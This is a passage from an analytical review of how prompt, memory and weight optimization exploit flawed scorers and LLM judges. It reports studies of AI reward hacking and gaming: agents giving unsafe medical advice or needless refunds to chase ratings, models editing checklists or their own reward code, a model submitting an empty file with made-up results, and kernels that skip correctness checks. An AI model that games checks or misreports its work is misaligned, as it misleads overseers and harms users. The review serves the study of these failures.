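| Benchmark | Flaw in the original scoring | Original scoring (%) | Repaired scoring (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Accepts an answer only if it is a bare integer | 32.0 → 87.3 | 85.8 → 87.7 |
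| SpreadsheetBench | Reads every cell with a formula as empty | 33.5 → 64.6 | 58.0 → 64.7 |
| HotpotQA | Rejects correct answers in different words | 40.2 → 63.6 | 77.0 → 82.8 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | One kind of option is always right when it appears | 29.0 → 56.1 | 49.6 → 47.9 |

On AIME, the score before optimization was misleadingly low. The model already solved about 86% of the problems, but the parser failed to read most of its answers. GEPA's prompt got the model to write answers the parser could read, so the final score of 87.3% is accurate. The 55-point gain isn't a gain in mathematical ability, and the danger is that someone will mistake it for one. Learning the required format is itself harmless, and even useful if another program has to read the answer.

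LiveMathematicianBench is a clearer case of exploitation. Some of its questions include an option stating that one of the other options is correct but a stronger result can be proved. Whenever this option appears, it is the right answer. The optimized text tells the model to choose it by default, so the model doesn't have to work out whether a stronger result exists. The same advice would produce wrong answers on a test where the option was sometimes wrong.

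Once this exploit was found, the model still had to act on it. Given a one-sentence rule, GPT-5.4 nano chose the option on only 4% of the questions where that option was correct, compared with 67% when given the optimized text. The optimized text gave a reason for the rule, listed the wordings to look out for and repeated the instruction just before the final answer. An optimizer can find wording that gets a frozen model to use a shortcut, even if the model ignores a blunt instruction to do so.

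GEPA's gains on HotpotQA are too large to be luck, but the audit found that about three quarters of GPT-5.4 nano's gain disappears when the scorer accepts correct answers that are worded differently. Better searching accounts for the rest. Part of the 20-point gain that Agrawal and colleagues reported for Qwen3 8B may also come from shorter answers, though Zeng and colleagues did not audit that model.

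No shortcut turned up in the other four benchmarks, where gains ranged from about 3 to 18 points, so gains from text optimization don't always depend on a flaw in the scorer. The repairs also have weaknesses. Several use a pair of LLM judges to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. On some benchmarks, the original prompt scores so well after the repair that there is little room to measure a real gain.

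Noisy scoring inflates the winner's score, and Zeng and colleagues explain why it also favors shortcuts over real improvements. Most real improvements are small and help on only some tasks, so they are hard to distinguish from noise. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, the selection rules of GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite picked the better of two texts only 48.6% of the time, no better than chance. A shortcut that raises the score on nearly every task has a large enough effect to stand out.

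The choice of optimizer can also affect how much a scorer is gamed. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) compared their optimizer of the same name with TextGrad on 148 writing requests, using code to check the responses for requirements such as length. PrefPO compares pairs of outputs and rewrites the prompt behind the worse one, while TextGrad revises a prompt using written criticism. Their success rates were similar (82.4% for PrefPO and 84.5% for TextGrad), but an LLM judge flagged 37% of PrefPO's prompts and 86% of TextGrad's for gaming the checks. In one flagged prompt, TextGrad had changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65".

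The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original requests, which no optimizer had touched, so the absolute rates are probably too high. A text of 65 sentences meets a request for at least 50, so the extra length is a Goodhart effect only if the user would have preferred a shorter text.

### Does a gain survive a change of judge?

Long answers to legal questions have no parser to repair. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the judge instead. They used open questions from Swiss law exams and two judges: Qwen3-32B, which tends to be lenient, and DeepSeek-V3, which is stricter. Four models wrote the answers.

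The optimizer, ProTeGi, has a model write criticisms of poor answers and edit the prompt to address them. In each round, the program looked for questions, out of a set of 60, on which a new prompt had scored below the original. The model used these failures to write another version. A separate set of 240 questions determined which prompt advanced to the next round. After six rounds, Elganayni and colleagues tested the result on 2,541 new questions, using both the judge that had guided the tuning and the other judge. The table shows the gains over the original prompt, in points out of 100.

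| Model writing the answers | Tuned and marked by lenient judge | Tuned by lenient, marked by strict | Tuned and marked by strict judge | Tuned by strict, marked by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.7 | 12.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 |

All eight prompts still showed a gain when the other judge scored them. Prompts tuned with the strict judge kept about 73% of their gain on average under the lenient one. Those tuned with the lenient judge gained slightly more under the strict judge than under their own, mainly because of the 12.1 points for Qwen3-235B. For three of the four models, the strict judge scored the prompt tuned with the lenient judge higher than the one tuned on its own feedback.

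Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the kind of feedback each judge gives. The strict judge objected to things that should not have been in an answer, so the prompts optimized against it accumulated prohibitions and details of particular cases. One of them warned against drifting from one named article of the criminal code to two others. The lenient judge pointed out omissions more often, which led to general advice on how to organize a legal analysis. This explanation is plausible, but there was only one judge of each kind, and the two also differ in size and developer. Using the lower of the two judges' marks as a combined score produced a gain of only 0.8 points in the one model they tried.

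The surviving gains may not all be real, because two judges can share a bias, and a preference for longer answers is an obvious candidate. Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found that the new answers were more detailed and legally plausible. All ten were also longer, and the judges did not penalize the length even when they mentioned it. The ten largest gains are also not a typical sample. Having lawyers blindly mark a random sample would provide much stronger evidence.

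The original prompt was also a weak starting point. On one of the ten questions, its restrictive wording kept the model from reaching the right answer. As with the AIME parser, some of the improvement may come from removing an obstacle.

### Errors the optimizer finds and errors it receives

Wahi distinguishes errors that a loop discovers from errors that people hand to it. People hand it an error when the feedback presents correct behavior as a failure to fix, as the wrong tax label did. The loop discovers an error when it finds a change that raises the score for the wrong reason. For example, nothing in the feedback pointed to the vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but using it raised the score more easily than writing better explanations.

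Wahi counts the placeholder rubric among the errors that the loop was given. It seems closer to an error that the loop found, since the fallback rating affected nothing until a broken prompt happened to trigger it. Answer formats can be either given or found. If the feedback shows the expected answer next to a rejected one that differs only in format, the rewriting model hardly needs to search for the accepted format.

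A discovered exploit is more likely when a program tries many versions and keeps the best, as GEPA does. A wrong label can affect the notes even without such a search. ACE never tests its bullets against a score, but its Reflector would probably treat the faulty tax label as the truth and write a lesson from it. Of the four methods, only Dynamic Cheatsheet would be safe from the label, because its curator isn't given labels.

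The flaws also call for different checks:

| Flaw | Example | How it gets into the text | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's taste | Standard vocabulary in explanations | The optimizer discovers it | A judge or person without the same taste |
| Parsing code | A rating of 3 for unreadable output | The optimizer discovers it, or reads it off the feedback | Reading the raw outputs, or marking them by meaning |
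| Wrong labels | Tax violations labeled compliant | The feedback hands it over | New labels from people |
| Predictable questions | The "stronger result" option | The optimizer discovers it | Questions written in another way |

A score can also be accurate and still leave out something important, as with the toxic tweets. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tuned a chatbot's instructions on harmful requests using different ratings of its answers. Tuning for helpfulness lowered the share of new harmful requests that the chatbot fulfilled from 7% to at most 5%, apparently because that rating also rewarded safe behavior. Tuning for correctness raised the share from 8% to as much as 27%. Zhao and colleagues also found that outsiders can do much more damage by corrupting the feedback than by adding harmful requests to the tuning data.

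## What happens when the score is the agent's own verdict or a user's approval?

The contract company's lawyers have reviewed 20 contracts, but its agent will handle thousands that no lawyer has read. To keep learning from those, the agent needs a substitute for the lawyers' marks. It could grade its own reviews, or review the same contract several times and check whether the results agree. In work that involves code, the program can run the code and check for errors. The company could also ask clients to rate the reviews. These substitutes cost much less than a lawyer's time, but a wrong review can score well on any of them.

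### Agreement among attempts

When the model compares attempts at a problem, Training-Free GRPO normally gives it the correct answer. In one experiment, the researchers withheld the answers, so the model had only the attempts to compare. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes the model as relying on "implicit majority voting, self-discrimination and self-reflection". The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and a Python tool.

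| Lessons in the prompt | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| Learned without answers | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| Learned with answers | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Lessons learned without answers produced only about a quarter of the gain that lessons learned with answers did on the 2024 exam, and about a fifth on the 2025 exam. A gain of 0.7 points is about a fifth of one question on a 30-question exam. The paper takes these gains as evidence that the method also works where answers are scarce. On the 51-question web search subset, lessons learned without answers left the single-attempt score at 66.7%, the same as with no lessons, while lessons learned with answers raised it by one question.

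Voting works when a model is right more often than not. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and the model picks the right one 80% of the time. The majority of five independent attempts will then be right 94% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 32% of the time, so voting makes the common mistake look more certain. Agreement is therefore least useful on the questions where the agent has most to learn. For example, an agent that doesn't know California's rule on non-compete clauses could approve the same illegal clause in all five reviews.

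### Feedback from running the code

ACE can also build its playbook without being given the correct answers. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results with DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld and two financial tasks. FiNER is the labeling task from earlier, and in Formula the model applies financial concepts and calculates a result. In the last two columns, the agent kept learning during the test.

| Task | No playbook (%) | Built beforehand, with answers (%) | Built beforehand, without answers (%) | Learning during the test, with answers (%) | Learning during the test, without answers (%) |
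|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 | – | 59.5 |
| FiNER | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 67.3 |
| Formula | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 | 76.5 | 78.5 |

On AppWorld, the playbook built without answers kept most of the gain. The agent's code calls the simulated apps, and a call with a wrong name or a missing password returns an error message. The Reflector can turn that message into a sound lesson about how the app works, whatever the task was.

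FiNER has nothing comparable. The model must choose one of 139 labels for each figure, and a wrong label looks just like a right one. Without the correct answers, the playbook built beforehand barely raised the score, and learning during the test lowered it by 3.4 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to "spurious or misleading signals", which can pollute the playbook. Without answers, results were much better on Formula than on FiNER, perhaps because a model can redo a calculation and notice a mistake.

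Zhang and colleagues ran Dynamic Cheatsheet with and without answers, which shows more clearly what the answers contribute. With answers, it scored 74.2% on FiNER and 69.5% on Formula, both better than the model with no notes. Without answers, it scored 68.3% and 62.5%, both worse. Across four models, Dynamic Cheatsheet without answers scored below the model with no notes in all seven comparisons on the financial tasks. ACE without answers did so in only one of 14, so the method's design matters too.

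Even on AppWorld, code that runs can be wrong. In the earlier roommate-payment example, a version of ACE that checked only for crashes could have recorded the faulty method as a success.

### What users reward

A customer's rating, unlike the agent's own verdict, comes from outside the model. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what happens when an agent's memory records which actions earned high ratings. They wrote 40 cases by hand, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent three past successes, three past failures and a new request. The instructions defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 out of 100.

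In one medical case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a patient who had been shot in the chest to rest, breathe steadily and drink plenty of water. It cited the success rates in its memory as the reason: 99% for reassuring the patient and suggesting lifestyle changes, and 1% for recommending an immediate trip to the emergency room. The memory's logs included a patient who was furious about an emergency visit for a problem that turned out to be a panic attack. In a customer service case, the same model refunded a customer's latest order when the customer asked about the exchange policy.

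Shao and colleagues call this "deployment-time reward hacking". The agent follows a shortcut associated with high scores in its memory, against the interests of the user or the business. They tested seven models. In one of three runs, an LLM judge found 191 of the 280 responses unsafe, ranging from 14 of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human judges disagreed with it on at most two responses per model. The rate of unsafe responses was 90% in customer service but 31% in finance, where some requests involved crimes such as stealing from a grandmother's retirement account. Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes trigger a model's safety training. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 sent a gunshot victim to the emergency room and explained that the low ratings in its memory seemed to come from patients who had no emergency.

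With no memory, none of the models gave an unsafe response, even though the instructions still defined success by satisfaction. This suggests that the memories caused the unsafe responses. But the judge's instructions may partly explain the result, because they ask whether past interactions led the agent to an inappropriate decision. If the judge got the same instructions for the runs without memory, it had little reason to label any response unsafe.

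The hand-written cases show that a model will often act on a bad lesson when its memory contains overwhelming evidence for it. They don't show that a real loop would write such a lesson, and no user rated the new responses, so the experiment didn't measure whether the proxy score rose. To address these gaps, Shao and colleagues ran a simulation in which the agent built its own memory. Qwen2.5-72B played both the customer and the service agent for 100 rounds. After each round, a language model evaluator rated the response, and the program stored the rating and comments in the agent's memory.

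Every ten rounds, the researchers checked the agent on ten test requests. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. One rewarded exploit can apparently be enough to cause such a collapse, though this was a single small simulation.

The result also depends on how the evaluator rated the agent. Under the evaluator instructions in the paper's appendix, which are for a sales scenario, the agent gets a high mark only if it lies about what a drone can do. A customer who rated this way would teach almost any learning agent to lie. Real customers are less extreme, but they like refunds, and they often can't tell good medical or legal advice from bad when they rate it. Patients who die after false reassurance leave no rating. As with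 the stock phrase, testing the agent on new customers wouldn't expose the problem.

Reminding the agents that their memories were only for reference lowered the average rate of unsafe responses in the hand-written cases from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Shao and colleagues also found a safety problem that arose without a flawed rating. They had a coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, collect strategies from fixing ordinary software bugs. With those strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The new prompt also told the agent to use its experience to complete the current task, which may account for part of the change. A control with that instruction but no strategies would have separated the two effects.

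### Why wrong answers get good grades

When an agent grades its own work, the false belief behind a wrong answer also tends to make the answer look right. A wrong answer should score zero, so any error in grading it raises its score. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and then grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4 mini approved 54%. These figures shouldn't be used to rank the models, because the researchers didn't establish the correct answers in the same way for each one.

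A generous grade on a one-off test affects only that result, but one stored in an agent's memory can affect many later tasks. If the program retrieves high-scoring memories first, the agent sees overrated mistakes more often. Even if it retrieves memories only by similarity to the new task, the agent is more likely to copy one labeled a success. Asadolahi and colleagues call this combination of inflated scores and greater influence the "Echo Gap".

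They tested a complete agent on BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions that the agent answers by writing database queries. For each question, the program showed the agent its four most similar past attempts, along with the grades it had given them. These grades barely distinguished correct queries from wrong ones, since the agent approved 90% of its correct queries and 76% of its wrong ones. As a result, 42% of the memories it had approved were wrong, compared with about 46% of all its memories.

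Asadolahi and colleagues argue that feedback made the memory worse over time. The agent erred on 32% of questions when none of the retrieved memories was a trusted mistake, and on 61% when all of them were. To estimate the effect, they used this formula for the share of trusted memories that are wrong:

eℓ / [eℓ + (1 − e)s]

Here e is the agent's error rate, ℓ is the share of wrong answers it approves, and s is the share of right answers it approves. With e at 32%, the formula gives 28%. If e rises as the memory gets worse, the prediction settles at 45%, close to the observed 42%.

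That match is weaker evidence of feedback than it appears. The 32% error rate comes from questions whose retrieved memories were clean, and those were probably easier questions. An agent with no memory made errors on 47.6% of the questions, and putting that rate into the formula gives 43%, so the memory could be this unreliable without feedback. The link between bad memories and new errors held at each level of difficulty, but similar questions about one database can fail for the same reason, whatever the agent remembers.

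Poor self-grading limited what the agent could learn from its experience, but memory still helped a little on BIRD. Accuracy with self-graded memory averaged 54.0% over two random orderings of the questions, compared with 52.4% for the agent with no memory.

### When a second judge helps

An obvious remedy is to have another model check the grades, but this works poorly if the second judge makes the same mistakes. Let b be the error in the agent's own grade for a memory, and let ν be the error in the second judge's score. Asadolahi and colleagues divide ν into a part that repeats the agent's error and a part uncorrelated with it:

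ν = βb + η

The program then moves each stored score some distance toward the second judge's score. If it chooses the best distance, it removes this share of the variance in the original errors:

(1 − β)²Var(b) / [(1 − β)²Var(b) + Var(η)]

Suppose b and η have equal variance. A judge that repeats none of the agent's error (β = 0) removes half the variance, one with β = 0.5 removes 20%, and one with β = 0.9 removes only about 1%. When β is 1 or more, no correction of this kind helps. The second judge's errors can therefore partly overlap with the agent's, but the benefit shrinks quickly as the overlap grows. Asadolahi and colleagues require that the judge's score track the truth and that its errors not follow the agent's, which they call the Error-Independence Assumption.

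Researchers tried several judges on 300 factual answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku had approved 144 of its own answers, but only 15 of those were correct. Before any correction, the stored scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth.

| Second judge | Correlation of its errors with Haiku's | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Stored scores' correlation with the truth after correction |
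|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, answering again to check for consistency | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Haiku, as an adversarial judge | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT-5.4 models | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| A check against retrieved information | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. When all three GPT-5.4 models agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. A check based on repeated answers from Haiku had errors unrelated to Haiku's grading errors, but it was a weak indicator of the truth, so independence isn't enough either.

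Looking up the facts worked far better than asking another model. The lookup was both more independent and much more accurate than GPT-5.4. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two advantages because no judge in the table was highly accurate while still repeating Haiku's errors.

Other studies have found similar problems with shared errors and self-grading. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) discusses a self-play study in which the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy on a hidden answer key stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), researchers removed each model's verdicts on its own behavior from a panel of four judges, and every final verdict that changed went from safe to misaligned.

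A judge's consistency does not guarantee its accuracy. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), an LLM judge gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases, yet it passed 92.3% of the attempts that the benchmark's scoring had failed. The study does not establish which of the two was wrong, and repeating the judge's test would not settle it.

### Checks that can only lower a score

Asadolahi and colleagues improved the BIRD agent's memory without a second judge or an answer key. Their program flagged a stored query as unreliable if it crashed, timed out, gave different results when run twice, or returned nothing when the question called for an answer. It also flagged queries that searched for a name that didn't appear in the question, which suggests that the agent had copied the name from an old memory. About 90% of the flagged queries were wrong.

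These checks missed many wrong queries, but accuracy still rose from 54.0% to 56.9%. The gain was 1.9 points with one ordering of the questions and 3.9 with the other. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.2 to 3.6, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The program used these checks only to lower a score. This makes sense because a crash is a strong sign that a query is wrong, while a query that runs may still answer the wrong question. An agent that counted every successful run as a success would learn to write code that runs, whether or not it answers the question correctly.

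Execution results and retrieved facts are the best substitutes for an answer key because they depend on something other than how convincing the output looks. Agreement among attempts supports a little learning when the model is usually right. When neither the agent nor the user can tell whether the work is correct, self-grades and satisfaction ratings mostly reward work that looks successful. The contract company could have a program check that each quoted clause appears in the contract and that each cited law exists. A review that failed either check would need correcting, but one that passed both could still have missed the illegal clause.

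## Does optimizing text exploit scorers less than training weights does?

A company that knows its scorer has flaws might prefer rewriting an agent's notes to retraining its model, hoping that this will exploit those flaws less. A fair test would start both methods from the same model, use the same flawed scorer and number of attempts for each, and measure true performance separately. None of the studies below does all of this with any of the four memory methods. In the closest study, reinforcement learning finds more exploits than searches that leave the weights frozen, but the difference is small and disappears on some tasks.

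### Sixty attempts at each set of rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. In each one, a model plays someone subject to the rules and writes a plan to earn as many points as possible. In one system it plays an airline passenger, who earns points for a cheap fare and can lose frequent-flyer miles for breaking the airline's terms. A known loophole is hidden-city ticketing, where a passenger buys a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and gets off at the connection.

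A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, identifies the actions in the plan, their effects and the points they earn. The first model gets the rules and the point values, but not the list of actions or their programmed effects, and it isn't asked to look for loopholes. Whenever a loophole works, the program adds a rule against it to the next prompt.

Thirty-two of the systems reproduce real regulations as they stood before regulators closed certain loopholes. Liu and colleagues measured recall, the share of those loopholes that a method rediscovered. Another 20 systems contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell the planted ones in invented worlds. An LLM judge decided whether a plan used a given loophole, and it agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs.

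The researchers compared RL with three searches that left the weights frozen. Every method used the same open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and made 60 attempts at each system:

- RL made six attempts in each of ten rounds and updated the weights after every round.
- Iterative prompting showed the model the growing list of new rules.
- Evolutionary prompting kept a population of plans, had the model combine and alter them, and retained the highest-scoring ones.
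- Best-of-n produced all 60 plans in one pass, with no feedback.

| Method | Recall, historical (%) | Precision, historical (%) | Recall, planted (%) | Recall, planted in invented worlds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 61.25 | 90.85 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Best-of-n | 53.75 | 84.34 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.44 | 78.73 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81 | 79.32 | 46.46 | 50.92 |

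Precision is the share of a method's plans that used a known loophole. The historical recall figures are consistent with ten known loopholes per system, or 320 in all. If that total is right, RL found 196 of them, best-of-n 172, evolutionary prompting 171 and iterative prompting 137.

Evolutionary prompting did slightly better than RL on the first set of planted loopholes, and best-of-n beat RL by 8.5 points on the second. Averaged over all 72 systems, recall was about 56% for RL, 55% for evolutionary prompting, 53% for best-of-n and 46% for iterative prompting.

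Liu and colleagues point out that each planted system's weaknesses are concentrated in one place, so there is little left to find after the first discovery. Real regulations have several weak points, which favors a method that keeps adapting. This would explain a tie on the planted systems, but not why RL fell behind best-of-n in the invented worlds.

Recall probably overstates how well evolutionary prompting works. On the historical systems, an LLM judge rated its plans 1.9 out of 4 for feasibility, compared with 2.8 for RL's, and Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the evolutionary prompting plans relied on invented details. The choice of model also mattered about as much as the choice of method. With four other models, the same RL procedure reached only 46% to 52% recall, less than the original model reached with best-of-n and no training.

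After RL on the historical systems alone, the model found more planted loopholes than after RL on the planted systems themselves, by more than 15 points at the best checkpoint (not shown in the table). Choosing the best of several checkpoints inflates that figure, and training on the whole historical set presumably took far more than 60 attempts. Still, the result suggests another advantage of RL, which is that changing the weights can teach a general skill at finding loopholes. The frozen-model searches started afresh on every system, so they could not carry such a skill over.

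### What the comparison leaves out

The paper opens with a chart showing RL's best score at 25 times that of iterative prompting, which peaked at 720 points. The chart covers one of the 72 systems, a social media system that awards a point for every 1,000 views. A single plan that the simulator credits with a huge audience can therefore multiply the score without using any more loopholes. Points also mean different things in different systems. In longer RL runs, the best score was 355 for airline tickets and 72,000 for government procurement.

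The chart therefore doesn't show that RL exploits rules 25 times as often. On the 32 historical systems, RL found about 1.4 times as many known loopholes as iterative prompting, the weakest alternative, and about 1.1 times as many as best-of-n.

None of the three frozen-model searches is a memory method, either. Best-of-n and evolutionary prompting search for a good plan for one system, whereas a memory method writes advice that an agent will read on many tasks. Iterative prompting adds text to the prompt, but that text lists loopholes that no longer work, roughly the opposite of a playbook, which would record what had worked. This may be why iterative prompting found fewer historical loopholes than best-of-n did with no feedback.

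Training-Free GRPO or GEPA might have found more loopholes than the searches in the table, or fewer.

### Reflection and training on the same tasks

An earlier experiment came closer to a memory method because the model could learn from its own scores. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI models tasks they could pass only by cheating. In one task, a checklist required research that the model had not done, and the model got a high reward only if it edited the checklist to make the work look finished. After each failure, the model saw its reward, wrote a reflection on how to do better and tried again with all of this still in its context.

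GPT-4o mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did so in 2% of the runs that allowed reflection. Extra tries alone can't explain the difference, because zero cases in 10,000 implies a rate of at most about 0.03% per attempt. At that rate, ten independent attempts would produce an edit at most about 0.3% of the time. For three other models, the rate rose from almost zero without reflection to as much as 97% with it. The models found the exploit through reflection alone, with no change to their weights.

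McKee-Reid and colleagues then trained GPT-4o mini on its own successful attempts at a series of such tasks. In one condition, each example came from a single attempt, and in the other the model could reflect and retry. Both conditions had the same budget of output tokens. They tested the trained model on new tasks without letting it reflect.

After training on examples found through reflection, the model occasionally edited the code that calculated its own reward in two of three runs. It never did this after training on single attempts, or when it reflected without training. The comparison is uneven because two of the three single-attempt runs stopped early for lack of successful examples. The experiment is evidence that training can make an exploit persist without reflection in the prompt, but with three small runs per condition, it is weaker evidence of how often this happens.

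Later work has removed the main artificial feature of these tasks, the lack of an honest way to succeed. *EvilGenie* (2025) records explicit reward hacking on programming problems by the coding agents OpenAI Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks that all had honest solutions, and 11 took shortcuts on some of them. Models can therefore cheat without repeated reflection, even on tasks that have honest solutions.

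### How training amplifies an exploit

Weight training can turn an occasional exploit into a model's normal behavior within a few hundred attempts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) showed this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* with a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, and a deliberately weak verifier. The model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, giving a 12-digit answer. The verifier checks only the last two digits. Each prompt contains a hint that is wrong in its first ten digits but right in its last two, so an answer copied from the hint passes.

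Moya and colleagues trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints, and answers that the verifier would reject. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, or 320 attempts. On new puzzles, the share of answers that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same thing happened in all five repetitions.

The verifier never rejects a correct answer, so the share of correct answers is

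p(1 − q)

where p is the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In this experiment q rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. Training raises p, but the verifier gives the same reward to a correct answer and a copied hint, so the reward doesn't hold q down. Performance falls once the growth of q costs more correct answers than the growth of p adds:

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

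Wrong answers that pass also contribute to the training signal in proportion to how common they are, so an exploit that is already frequent tends to become more frequent. In simpler simulations, Moya and colleagues varied the starting value of q. Correctness rose throughout the run when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when it started at 50%.

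The language model had learned to copy hints before RL began, so the experiment measures how strongly RL amplifies a known exploit rather than how readily RL discovers one. The experiment also has no condition that optimizes text instead of weights. If an optimizer wrote one sentence telling the model to copy the hint, and the model obeyed it, that sentence might have the same effect as GRPO over 320 attempts.

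Training also amplifies flaws that nobody planted. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, with an LLM judge marking each answer against a list of criteria. The weaker of their two judges, GPT-4o mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. A common mistake was giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

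Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel whether the answers really met the criteria that the judge had just started to credit. During training, the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

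With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The HealthBench score kept improving to the end of training. The model, questions and training settings were the same with both judges, so the better judge greatly reduced exploitation without any change to the optimization method.

Comparing the weak-judge result with the experiment on Swiss law exams gives little evidence about whether frozen weights made the law prompts safer. In the law experiment, all eight prompts tuned against one LLM judge also showed a gain under another, but the model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained improved somewhat under the panel too before it leveled off. The law prompts went through only six rounds of revision, and the two experiments used different questions, judges and models.

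### Shortcuts that a frozen model already knows

Thaman's benchmark includes DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which began from the same pretrained model. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero's relied on RL. V3 exploited the tasks 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four families of tasks. In one case, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the script that would check its submission, saw that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty model file along with made-up results.

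The two models share a pretrained model and were tested on the same tasks with the same tools, but their later training differed in more than the use of RL, so Thaman treats the result as an association. Models trained with RL don't always have high exploitation rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training combined RL with other methods, had rates of zero on the standard tasks and 1.8% and 1.2%, respectively, on harder versions.

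These models were not learning during the test and had no notes. A company that optimizes text usually starts with a frozen model that has already been through RL, so the risks of weight training and text optimization are not wholly separate. With a model like R1-Zero, shortcuts will appear more often in the transcripts that the rewriting model reads. If the scorer rewards those shortcuts, the rewriting model may write them into the notes as advice.

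Search with existing models can find holes in the scoring program. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write fast programs for graphics chips, known as kernels. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and several from OpenAI (Import AI, 2025). Sakana reported that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard ones.

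Outside testers could not confirm the speeds Sakana AI claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's subsequent statement, which acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, the exploit let the system avoid the check for correct output.

Kernel writing is prone to this sort of exploit because the scorer has to measure both speed and correctness, and a program that skips the work is very fast. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an updated test of kernel writing, lists several common tricks, such as calling ready-made operations instead of writing a kernel.

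The AI CUDA Engineer's exploit shows that search can game a scorer without retraining a model. But the system was revising the code being scored, whereas a memory optimizer revises advice for later tasks, so the exploit doesn't show that notes would have led an agent to use the same trick on new tasks.

### Reach, search budget and feedback

If training weights does exploit scorers more than optimizing text, one possible reason is that retraining can produce behavior that no notes could elicit from a frozen model. In that case, the difference would remain even if the text optimizer had more attempts.

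Some evidence suggests that optimizing text can raise scores only to a limited extent in ordinary tasks. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to bring the rate at which Qwen3-8B endorsed users' actions closer to the human rate. GEPA scored about 8,000 responses and never found an instruction that beat the original. The search may have been inadequate, or the target may have been too hard, because the score depended on matching one particular person's response to each prompt. In another experiment, described in the next section, optimized prompts earned less reward than RL in two of three environments.

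Even if optimizing text can produce fewer behaviors than training weights, it could still find exploits that a frozen model carries out on request, such as using the stock phrase in the contract example.

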